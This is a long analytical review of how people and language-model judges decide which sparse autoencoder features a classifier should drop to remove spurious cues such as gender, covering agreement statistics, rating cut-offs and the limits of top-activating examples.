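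*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) offers some evidence that the pooled procedure is stable. It extended the study to the remaining 768 ImageNet classes, where workers judged 468 of 3,840 pairs spurious. That is 12 per cent, close to the 14 per cent in the first study. However, the rates could be this similar even if workers disagreed a lot about individual features.

"Spurious" was difficult to define. In their first trials, Singla and Feizi told workers that a spurious attribute was one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers correctly applied this definition and marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The researchers then redefined spurious attributes as those that are not part of the object, which made limbs core. A high kappa under either definition would not have shown that the workers'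 answer depended on the definition.

The final definition works because objects in photographs have edges, so a worker can see whether the heat map covers the bird or the water. A biography has no such boundary between a nurse's profession and her gender. Singla and Feizi warn that their method might not find cues such as gender or race, which have no particular location in an image.

### Judging a concept by its name

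Some of these difficulties disappear if the judge doesn't have to work out what a feature is. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) rebuilt image classifiers to predict from a list of named concepts. For each concept, they learned a direction in the network's activations, usually from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. They then fitted a sparse weighted sum over the concept scores. A user can read the names and weights and delete a concept that looks out of place.

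In a user study, 30 people pruned about 3.65 concepts per scenario in about 34 seconds. Their edits achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement from a greedy procedure that chose concepts by their measured effect on accuracy. The edits required neither retraining the classifier nor data from the setting in which it would be used.

This is good evidence that ordinary users can make useful relevance decisions quickly when they know what each component represents. A SHIFT judge must first infer what a feature represents from passages and promoted tokens, and can get that wrong before judging its relevance. The names can also be misleading, because a direction learned from 50 pairs of images may respond to something else those images share. The average number of deletions doesn't show whether the 30 people deleted the same concepts. Different selections can produce similar gains if several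 of the listed concepts carry the same unwanted information.

### When nobody has mentioned the cue

The judges in the biography experiment knew that gender was the cue, and the *FIND* workers had instructions about gendered terms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without such knowledge. They planted cues by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as dependent on a cue if adding the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85 per cent of them to the cue's class. They therefore knew whether each model depended on its cue, whereas nobody knew the right answer for the individual features in SHIFT.

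They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked them to assess classifiers of dog breeds. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the important pixels, scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Each participant rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, and gave a reason.

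If participants had not heard about the signals, none of the explanations helped them detect that a model relied on one. Among those who had, the researchers found evidence that only the concept scores helped, and only for signals visible in the image. In separate measurements without participants, heat maps sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not use, so a person relying on them could raise a false alarm as well as miss a real problem.

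This casts doubt on the claim that SHIFT works when nobody knows the cue in advance, but the two tasks differ. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to judge a whole model, which required them to notice the cue somewhere in the explanations. A SHIFT judge has to assess each feature in a list, which makes it harder to overlook a cue that has its own feature.

The last experiment in *FIND* supports this more hopeful reading. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of the words the classifiers had learned to associate with atheism were names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider. Workers judged each feature by its word cloud, apparently without being warned about names, and their votes disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup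 posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, where the names didn't help.

In a classifier of clothing reviews, workers also disabled a feature that fired on phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in favourable reviews but don't express an opinion. This classifier's gains on other kinds of review were small, at most 0.006 in macro F1.

People can therefore spot a cue that nobody has pointed out, at least if they judge one feature at a time and the cue plainly has nothing to do with either class, as with a stranger's surname and atheism. But most workers kept features like "She supervises nursing students", which are connected with nursing, despite instructions to disregard gender.

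### The missing measurement for SAE features

None of these studies used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the relevance decision, and in the SAE studies that involved several people, they judged something other than relevance. The 93 per cent agreement in *Many Are My Names* concerned the effects of features on text, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater said yes. It corresponds to a kappa of 0.86 if each rater said yes to half the passages, but only 0.26 if each said yes to 95 per cent of them. The psychologists in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* gave a joint verdict, which doesn't show how often they agreed.

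These SAE studies and the two biography experiments therefore give no figure for how often two people agree that an SAE feature is irrelevant to a task. The studies of other networks can't provide one either. Their majority judgments often improved the classifiers, so people's judgments contain useful information, but a majority judgment can be useful even when the people voting often disagree.

Measuring agreement directly would take little effort. Marks and colleagues have released their code, data and autoencoders, so two or more people could independently judge the same 67 features, with written instructions and the option of answering "can't tell". They would need to write down what they think each feature is before judging it, because otherwise a disagreement about the feature would look the same as a disagreement about the task. Some of the judges should not know that gender is the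 cue.

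## How well do language models judge relevance?

Karvonen and colleagues checked their model judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, against human labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This agreement is better than chance, but low for a model whose labels are used unchecked.

Whether a feature is deleted also depends on the cut-off applied to its rating. Karvonen and colleagues set their cut-off so that even a faint relation counts. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cut-off near the opposite end of the scale, so the two methods can treat the same feature differently even when their judges agree about it.

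### A score from 0 to 4

The prompt that Karvonen and colleagues wrote tells Claude to analyse a "neuron", meaning a feature, and gives it a list of concepts, such as gender and seven professions. Each marked token in the passages comes with the strength of its activation. The promoted tokens follow, with a note that they may be more informative than the passages. Claude then writes one sentence about the passages, one about the promoted tokens and up to three explaining its decision, and scores every concept on this scale:

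| Score | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most of the examples and promoted tokens are clearly related to the concept |
| 3 | About half are directly related |
| 2 | Some examples are directly related, and some more are distantly related |
| 1 | No example is directly related, but single tokens are distantly related to the general domain |
| 0 | Nothing is even distantly related to the broader field |

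The scale mostly measures how much of the evidence is related to a concept. It doesn't measure how useful the feature would be for recognising a profession. With five passages, "about half" means two or three, so one passage can change the score.

One of the worked examples also teaches the judge a loose idea of relatedness. It shows a feature that fires on broadcasting words, in passages about a pirate radio station in Dublin and a television news executive. The sample answer scores the feature 4 for "filmmaker" and 0 for everything else. A person might reasonably give it 1 or 2 for "filmmaker", because neither passage is about making films. The researchers may have wanted a looser standard, because they had noticed that Claude gave too many zeros.

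### Sixty labels

Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at the ones where their ratings differed from Claude's, and revised the prompt. They calculated the two kappas after this revision and don't mention holding back any labelled examples. They therefore seem to have used the same 60 labels to improve the prompt and to test it, which probably makes the judge look better than it is. A change of wording that fixes one disagreement raises kappa even if it doesn't improve the judge's ratings of other features. The size of this effect is unknown, because the paper gives no kappa for the original prompt.

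Sixty is also a small number. An approximate standard error for kappa is

SE = √[ pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²) ]

where pₒ is the observed agreement, pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and n is the number of examples. The paper doesn't report pₒ or pₑ, so any interval needs an assumption. If pₑ was 0.5, a kappa of 0.44 means that Claude and the human labels agreed on 72 per cent of the examples and disagreed on about 17 of the 60. The standard error is then 0.116, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.21 to 0.67. For profession, the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.79. The two overlap so much that the data can't show that Claude judged profession better than gender.

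The uncertainty would be greater if most of the features were unrelated to gender. For example, if 82 per cent of Claude's labels and 82 per cent of the human labels were "unrelated", pₑ would be about 0.7, and the interval for gender would run from 0.12 to 0.76.

Karvonen and colleagues treat any kappa above 0.4 as reasonable and say that both results meet their minimum requirements. That is defensible for their purpose, because they used the judge to compare many dictionaries, and some of its mistakes on individual features should average out. Someone repairing a single classifier has only one list of features, so each mistake matters more.

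The paper also doesn't report how many people did the labelling, or whether kappa compares the full scores or only the division into related and unrelated. Claude's kappa of 0.44 would make it nearly as good as another person if two people would reach only 0.5 on the same features, but a poor substitute if they would reach 0.8.

### Where a false negative ends up

Karvonen and colleagues report that Claude was prone to false negatives, giving a score of 0 to features that were related to the concept. They therefore decided to "keep" every feature that scored 1 or higher. The effect of this rule depends on where they keep the feature, and the paper describes two possibilities.

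In SHIFT, the researchers ablate the candidates that Claude scores as unrelated to the desired concept. Suppose the desired concept is profession, and one candidate fires on "dissertation" and "faculty". If Claude mistakenly scores it 0 for "professor", this false negative leads the researchers to delete a feature that the classifier should use (a wrongful removal). The low cut-off protects against this, because the researchers keep any feature with even a faint relation to a profession. But they would also miss a cue by keeping a feature that fires mainly on women's names and scores 1 for "nurse" because a few of the passages are set in hospitals.

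The paper's more general account of feature selection suggests the reverse. In that account, the researchers look for features that belong to a given concept and use the judge to filter the list for interpretability. If the concept is gender and they ablate the features on that list, a gender feature that Claude wrongly scores 0 drops off the list and stays in the classifier, so the mistake is a missed cue. The results section doesn't resolve the question, because it describes the ablated features both as the original SHIFT method's selection and as filtered for interpretability.

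The ambiguity also affects features the judge can't interpret. The prompt instructs Claude to decide that a feature is unrelated to any concept if it can't find a coherent description. The researchers would then ablate the feature under the SHIFT account, but leave it alone under the general account. In the original human experiment, Marks and colleagues left features in place if nobody could interpret them. If the SHIFT account is right, automation reversed that policy.

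Whichever account is right, a score of 0 can mean either that the feature is clearly about something else or that the judge cannot tell what it is about. A separate answer for the second case would avoid the confusion.

### Yes, Probably, Maybe or No

Wu and colleagues' method does have such an answer. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on activations from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and then fine-tuned it on data from each of three tasks: detecting toxic requests to a chatbot, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and diagnosing a disease from a doctor-patient conversation.

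SHIFT's judges saw only the few dozen features that drove the classifier. Wu and colleagues describe no such shortlist and argue that people can't read a dictionary of this size, so they have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judge the features in four steps.

1. Collect the ten text spans from the task's own data that activate the feature most strongly, each at most 32 tokens long.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini to summarise what the spans have in common. It can also answer "Cannot Tell".
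3. In a separate conversation, ask it whether the summary fits the spans.
4. Ask it whether the feature is relevant to the task. The possible answers are "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" and "No", and a written rubric explains what relevance means for each task.

The third step can catch a summary that has little to do with the spans. It is less likely to catch a pattern that GPT-4o-mini misses both times, and it doesn't check the relevance rating.

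This judge sees no promoted tokens, but it has two advantages over Claude in the earlier experiment. Its examples come from the kind of text that the classifier will process, whereas Claude's came from general web text. It also has a rubric, which the researchers based on earlier work such as published guidelines for labelling harmful content. Unlike a bare list of concepts, a rubric can specify what the designers want the classifier to use. This could matter a lot, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers suggests, because a stricter written rule there led to a different choice of features.

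Even a low error rate matters because there are so many features. After fine-tuning on the toxicity data, about 12,000 features never fired on it, which leaves about 53,000 to judge. If GPT-4o-mini misjudged one in a hundred of them, it would make more than 500 mistakes. Many of those mistakes would be about features the classifier barely uses, but without a shortlist nobody knows which ones are harmless.

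In the paper's main text, a feature is unintended if it has a clear meaning and any rating other than "Yes", but in the appendix it is unintended if its rating is lower than "Probably". A feature rated "Probably" is therefore unintended by the first definition and acceptable by the second. The paper doesn't report how many features received each rating, so a reader can't tell how much the difference matters.

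### One feature under three cut-offs

A classifier meant to separate nurses from professors might have a feature that fires on the word "hospital". Some of the feature's top passages are about nurses on a ward, and others are about donors, new buildings or car accidents. The feature is related to nursing, but many people in hospitals aren't nurses.

A score of 2 for "nurse" would be reasonable on Karvonen and colleagues' scale, and under their account of SHIFT the feature would be kept. GPT-4o-mini might answer "Probably", in which case the feature would be removed under the rule in Wu and colleagues' main text but kept under the rule in their appendix. If it answered "Maybe", the feature would be removed under both rules.

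The table shows the rules side by side. The two scales correspond only roughly, because one is based on the number of related examples and the other on an overall opinion.

| Judge's opinion of the feature | Score of 1 or more stays | Only "Yes" stays | "Yes" and "Probably" stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly related (3 or 4, "Yes") | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Partly related (2, "Probably") | Keep | Remove | Keep |
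| Faintly related (1, "Maybe") | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Unrelated (0, "No") | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| No clear meaning | Remove | Keep | Not stated |

The first rule is more likely to miss cues, and the second is more likely to remove features wrongly. Which is better depends on the task, and neither paper reports how changing the cut-off affects the results. In their sensitivity tests, Wu and colleagues vary the layer of the language model and the strength of the penalty for using unintended features, but not the relevance rating at which a feature counts as unintended.

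An experiment on a different kind of text analysis suggests that testing the cut-off might be worthwhile. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports that the models that agreed best with people gave the same rating 79 per cent of the time, but kappa between people and models was only 0.34 to 0.44. The rank correlations were higher, at 0.50 to 0.62, so the models often put items in a similar order to people without giving them the same ratings. If models that judge features behave this way too, moving the cut-off could bring their verdicts closer to people's without changing the prompt. But the models in that experiment, such as Claude 2.1, are now several generations old.

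### What the human check covered

Wu and colleagues assess whether their judge's explanations are reasonable to humans by discussing selected features themselves. They do not report using outside raters, how many features they examined, or any measure of agreement.

Of the five features printed for the toxicity task, GPT-4o-mini rated three relevant: requests for someone's home address, plans for theft, and threats to air travel. It rated the other two irrelevant: one that fires on the word "According" and one about repairs with Crazy Glue. These ratings look sensible, although the theft feature is less clear than its "Yes" suggests, because only four of its ten spans mention robbing or stealing and three begin with "I'm planning a trip". None of the five received "Probably" or "Maybe", so the examples don't test the ratings on which the two cut-offs differ.

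GPT-4o-mini seems to have misjudged one feature from the chatbot task. The feature's spans include "Diablo II: Lord of Dest", "George Harrison's 'My Sweet'" and "Goldberg Vari", along with a Japanese mayonnaise and a product with the model name "901". GPT-4o-mini summarised them as references to diverse cultural items and rated the feature relevant to helpfulness. Wu and colleagues single out the feature as particularly noteworthy and don't question the rating.

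Most of these spans stop partway through a name or title. The model number also fits this pattern, though not the cultural explanation. If the feature responds to unfinished names, it has little to do with whether a reply is helpful, and the judge approved a feature that should have counted as unintended. The crowd raters in Marks and colleagues' experiment also tended to name a topic and overlook syntax.

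The check makes this kind of error easy to miss, because a reader who sees the summary first will look for cultural references in the spans and find several. In a stronger check, people would describe and rate the feature before seeing the model's answer.

### Agreement with people on related questions

Other experiments compare models with people on questions close to relevance, and the results vary widely.

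The worst result comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, which compared Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open model, with three psychologists. Qwen and the psychologists read text that a language model had written with each feature turned up or down, and decided whether the feature controlled a personality trait. The published counts are enough to calculate kappa.

| | Panel: valid | Panel: not valid | Total |
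|---|---|---|---|
| Model: valid | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model: not valid | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model and the panel agreed on 505 features, or 70 per cent, but chance alone would give 56 per cent, so kappa is only 0.31. The model found three quarters of the features that the panel accepted.

Before the psychologists discussed their answers, their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, averaged 0.74 across the five traits and was never below 0.63. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the model's, because it describes agreement among individuals, while the model was compared with a consensus. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that trained people could agree on an answer that the model often missed. The researchers kept the model as a first filter and had a psychologist audit its labels, with the panel of three deciding uncertain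 cases.

Here Qwen accepted too many features, while Claude missed real relations. Lowering the cut-off, as Karvonen and colleagues did, would therefore have made Qwen's results worse. Anyone using a new judge or asking a new question would first have to find out whether the judge accepts too many features or too few.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated score did much better. Two people rated the plausibility of one interpretation for each of 40 features, without seeing the automated score or each other's ratings. They agreed on 37 of the 40 pass-or-fail judgements (kappa 0.826). The automated score agreed with one of them on 38 and with the other on 37, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the researchers chose features with low, middle and high scores, so the sample probably contains many easy cases. Two people are also more likely to agree when given a ready-made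 interpretation. When the same two people had to assign each feature a category, which the paper calls a relation label, their agreement fell to 70 per cent and their kappa to 0.576.

Models also come close to people at predicting when a feature fires. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the standard automated interpretability test on 30 features from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. But the feature scores based on the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.74 with those based on the people's.

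These two figures are compatible. Each person made 450 predictions, 15 per feature, so a mismatch rate of 2.7 per cent is about 12 predictions. If most features get nearly perfect scores, a dozen mismatches can change their order considerably. The percentage match can also be high because most passages have the same correct answer. A match of 97.3 per cent makes GPT-5-mini a plausible replacement for people in this test, but it doesn't measure how well the model would judge relevance.

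An even narrower question, whether a feature's top five promoted tokens are meaningful, gave a similarly high figure. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Llama-3-70B-Instruct saw only those tokens, and its verdicts agreed with a rule-based classifier's with an average kappa of 0.83. The comparison used 1,000 features that passed the rules and 1,000 that failed at each sampled layer, so sampling error is small. However, it compares a model with a set of rules, and people only checked the rules' thresholds on a sample of features.

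Models therefore seem better at recognising a pattern than at judging whether it is relevant to a task. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different models, features and raters. But it fits the biography results, where Claude had to decide whether a feature was "related" to a profession and had little guidance on what "related" meant.

### Would several judges be better than one?

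A majority vote among several models is more reliable than one model's judgment only if the models make different mistakes.

Different models often agree about features. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of features from Pythia-70M, using 15 top-activating passages for each, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. The comparison includes no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether the models agreed because they were right or because they made the same mistakes. Two models could easily give the unfinished-names feature the same high score because both mistakenly saw culture as its theme.

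An experiment on another subject can be used to estimate how often models make the same mistakes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models rate chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and compared the ratings with a human consensus. Kappa with the humans was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. The majority vote of all three had a kappa of 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone.

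If two judges made their mistakes independently, and everyone gave positive ratings equally often, the kappa between them would be the product of their kappas with the humans:

κ(A, B) = κ(A, human) × κ(B, human)

| Pair of models | Expected if mistakes were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Gemini and Kimi | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen and Kimi | 0.38 | 0.58 |

All three pairs of models agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, and with positive and negative ratings equally common, a majority vote would have reached about 0.85. The models probably found the same replies difficult and misjudged them in the same way, or the human consensus may sometimes have been wrong where the models were right. The calculation doesn't show which explanation is right, but in both cases a second or third model adds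 less than its individual score suggests.

The same experiment also shows the risk of relying on one overall figure. The majority vote's kappa with the humans ranged from 0.34, for whether a reply embellished what the user had said, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help. A model's reliability in judging features may vary just as much between concepts, so a good result on gender wouldn't show that the same model can recognise flattery or politeness.

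Prompt wording is another source of variation, and adding more models doesn't remove it. Karvonen and colleagues revised their prompt but don't report how many verdicts changed. Wu and colleagues describe a single rubric for each task. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, each model rated every feature three times, but with settings that minimise randomness and apparently with the same prompt, so the repetitions wouldn't show whether wording affects the ratings. A simple test would be to paraphrase the instructions, shuffle the passages and count how many features change from "keep" to "remove".

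Newer models may well judge relevance better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini did. The results for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't settle this, because those models predicted activations and rated coherence but weren't asked which features to remove from a classifier. Repeating the biography comparison with a current model would answer the question more directly, but it would need more labels. Under the same assumptions as before, measuring a kappa of 0.44 to within 0.1 takes about 310 labelled features, none of which should have been used to write the prompt.

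## How do top-activating examples mislead a judge?

Judges are usually shown a feature's top-activating examples, which are a poor sample of what the feature does. A feature may fire on thousands of tokens, and a judge can learn little about the rest from the ten passages where it fires most strongly. Better agreement between judges wouldn't solve this, because the same ten passages can mislead them all.

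### Ten passages about nursing

Suppose a feature fires on 2,040 tokens in 400 biographies of people from many occupations. It fires with a strength of about 9 on 40 tokens, which are words like "nursing" and "ward", and about 2 on the other 2,000, which are all "she" or "her". The marked tokens in the ten top-activating passages would all be nursing words, so a judge would call this a nursing feature and keep it in a classifier meant to tell nurses from professors.

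But the classifier in the biography experiment averages activations over the whole text, so many weak activations can outweigh a few strong ones. The pronouns here account for 4,000 of the feature's total strength of 4,360, or 92 per cent. The table adds up the feature's strength in four biographies of equal length. Each nurse's biography contains two nursing words, and each woman's contains ten pronouns.

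| Biography | From nursing words | From pronouns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Male nurse | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Female professor | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature pushes the prediction towards "nurse" slightly more for a female professor than for a male nurse. A judge should remove it, assuming other features also respond to nursing words. The judge would not notice the problem from the ambiguous set, because the feature separates that set's two groups perfectly.

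### What the weaker activations respond to

A feature can behave like this because of how an SAE calculates its strength. The SAE takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds an offset and, in the simplest design, replaces any negative result with zero. The strength is high for tokens that match the weights closely and low for those that match only partly. Training doesn't require the partial matches to have the same meaning as the close ones.

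How much this matters depends on the classifier. If it used only the feature's highest activation strength in each biography, the male nurse's biography would score 9 and the female professor's would score 2, and keeping the feature would be reasonable.

One remedy is to show the judge passages from the whole range of activation strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing explanations that hold in a broader set of activating contexts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ignore the ranking and have a language model label each feature from ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

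Random sampling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a rare use. Ten random activations of the invented feature would all be pronouns 82 per cent of the time, and the judge would then not learn that the feature also responds to nursing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses a mixture for a different purpose. It takes the ten strongest examples and adds five chosen with a probability that rises with their strength. From this mixture, a judge of the invented feature would see ten nursing words and, on average, between four and five pronouns. The judge would also need to know how common each kind is, or nursing would still look like the main use.

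A wider sample can also make descriptions vaguer. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* cites earlier work in which more context had this effect on explanations. A judge who sees both kinds of passage might write "women and healthcare", which is accurate for this feature but doesn't indicate which of the two the classifier mostly receives.

### The same neuron in different corpora

The dataset the examples come from can also change what a judge sees. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before researchers applied SAEs to language models. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer activation at a marker placed at the start of the sentence, then looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons.

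The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested a clear description in each of three datasets, but the three descriptions were unrelated. In Quora questions, the top sentences were about what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

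The researchers then annotated sets of ten sentences from four corpora. Two annotators examined each set without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 | 0 | 6 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 14 | 11 |

Annotators agreed most about the neurons, but each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions through BERT's activations, which nobody would expect to encode a concept, produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

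Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the corpora occupying different regions of BERT's activation space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and share a theme, but they differ from corpus to corpus. The ranges of the ten strongest activations from two corpora overlapped in only 38 per cent of comparisons. In the rest, a judge shown the top ten passages from both corpora combined would have seen passages from only one.

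Some patterns held more widely. In each corpus, for between 23 and 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. 7.4 per cent of pairs showed a trend in both the novels and the first Wikipedia set.

These results are historical background and do not measure SAE features, which fire on far fewer texts than a BERT neuron does. But SHIFT has the same kind of mismatch, because its judges read general text such as The Pile while its classifier reads biographies. The mismatch is mostly harmless for embedding-layer features, which ignore context, but it is more likely to mislead judges about features in later layers. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that features for biographical text in a sample of The Pile often occurred together with features for category labels, because the texts were Wikipedia articles that listed their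 categories. A judge who saw those passages might mistake a biographical feature for one that detects page formatting.

Showing the judge examples from the task's own data would avoid this mistake. Jiang and colleagues relabelled all the features of an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, using text from The Pile and a collection of chatbot conversations. They then used the labels to search for texts with properties such as a certain tone. The new labels improved the search on datasets similar to the text used for labelling. This is encouraging, but finding texts by their properties is a different task from deciding which features a classifier may use.

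But SHIFT's own training data would be a poor source of examples. In the ambiguous set, every biography of a woman is about a nurse, so the passages for a gender feature and a nursing feature would come from the same biographies. A judge could still recognize a simple pronoun feature from the marked tokens, but not a feature that depends on the surrounding text. The Pile has an advantage here because it mentions women in many other roles. Biographies from the other occupations would combine both advantages without needing gender or profession labels.

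### Texts on which the feature stays silent

Top-activating examples are all texts on which the feature fired, so they can't show where it failed to fire. A judge who reads ten passages about nursing naturally assumes that an eleventh would activate the feature too. Tian and colleagues measured how often this assumption holds, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

They collected 15 activating examples for each feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They did not show the model a description of the feature, because an inaccurate description could produce unsuitable texts and make the feature seem less sensitive than it was.

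The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Most features scored well. However, of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on no more than half of the new texts they should have matched, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24, so clear examples only weakly predict how a feature will respond to new texts.

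Some texts could have failed to activate a feature because the language model wrote texts that didn't really match the feature's examples. To check, human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 passages that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 unrelated. At least one of the researchers helped with the ratings, but the blinding and the control texts make the result fairly convincing.

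The 6 per cent figure may not apply to other features. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passage was shortened. The remaining features are probably more common and simpler than average. Average sensitivity was also higher in smaller dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. But SAEs of the simplest design consistently did poorly, and the Pythia-70M dictionaries from the biography experiment appear to use a similar design.

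Low sensitivity affects the features a judge removes differently from those the judge keeps. If a feature for women's first names misses half of them, the judge is still right to remove it because it encodes gender, but the names it misses stay in the classifier's input.

A feature that the judge keeps as relevant can still carry an unintended cue because of where it fails to fire. Suppose a feature fires on nursing words in 95 per cent of female nurses' biographies and 45 per cent of male nurses'. Its top examples would be about nursing, so a judge would keep it, even though it would help a classifier recognise female nurses more often than male ones. Testing the feature on generated texts might not expose this either. If most of the original examples concern women, the new ones probably will too, and the feature will get a high score. A better test would change only the names and pronouns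 in the same texts and compare how often the feature fires, but the judge would have to suspect gender first.

### When a specific feature takes over

One cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. In an example Tian and colleagues take from Chanin and colleagues, a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra because another feature covers algebra.

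The penalty on total strength encourages this. Suppose the direction u stands for "female", and v, at right angles to it, stands for whatever distinguishes "she" in medical passages from "she" elsewhere. Both have length 1, and the activation on such a token is x = u + v. An SAE can rebuild x in two ways:

- A general "female" feature and a medical feature both fire with strength 1. The total strength is 2.
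- One specific feature points along (u + v)/√2 and fires with strength √2, or about 1.41. The general feature stays at zero.

The dictionary can rebuild x exactly using either the general and specific features together or the specific feature alone. Training favours the specific feature alone because it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The general feature still fires on "she" in novels and news reports, so its top examples don't show that it fails to fire where the specific feature has replaced it.

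A judge of the biography classifier would correctly remove the general feature, but this would change nothing in medical passages, where the feature is already inactive. All of the "female" direction would remain in the activation there, carried by another feature. Because that feature's examples come from hospitals and clinics, a judge could easily keep it as relevant to nursing. The invented feature from the start of this discussion, which fires on "she" only in nurses' biographies, could arise this way.

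To detect absorption, a judge needs passages that match the description but don't activate the general feature, along with a list of the features that do activate there. More examples of the general feature activating wouldn't reveal the problem, however widely sampled. Tian and colleagues suggest that their generated texts could help researchers study groups of features that cover a concept together. They also tested Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries, and found that average sensitivity still fell as the dictionaries grew. That result reflects all causes of low sensitivity, not just absorption.

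In the biography experiment, absorption probably did little damage, since Marks and colleagues' retrained classifiers made hardly any use of gender.

### Readable features from an untrained network

Even coherent examples that represent the feature well may be weak evidence of what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models that had random parameters and could not predict text.

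For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations based on activating examples. It then used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in further passages were the right ones. On the largest model, scores for the random copies were similar to those for the trained model. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a token appeared, so that it couldn't recognise repeated words, and scores fell almost to chance.

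The control network has random parameters, but it still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction that fires on "she". The top-activating passages look coherent because they all contain "she".

Heap and colleagues also measured how a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its total strength that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

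H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that fires only on "she" has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its strength evenly among eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features respond to more abstract patterns. In the random copies, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

The researchers conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they accept that some features of trained models clearly do reflect learning. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider on small models such as Pythia-70M, which the original SHIFT experiment used. They also discuss earlier work on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A related check, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),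 reports that random baselines remain competitive with a fully trained SAE on four measures.

This is less of a problem for a SHIFT judge, because a feature that detects "she" is an unintended cue whether or not the model needed training to produce it. The ten embedding-layer features that accounted for much of the effect in the biography experiment are of roughly this kind. The random networks do give reason for caution about bigger claims, such as inferring from ten tidy passages that a feature represents womanhood or the work of a nurse.

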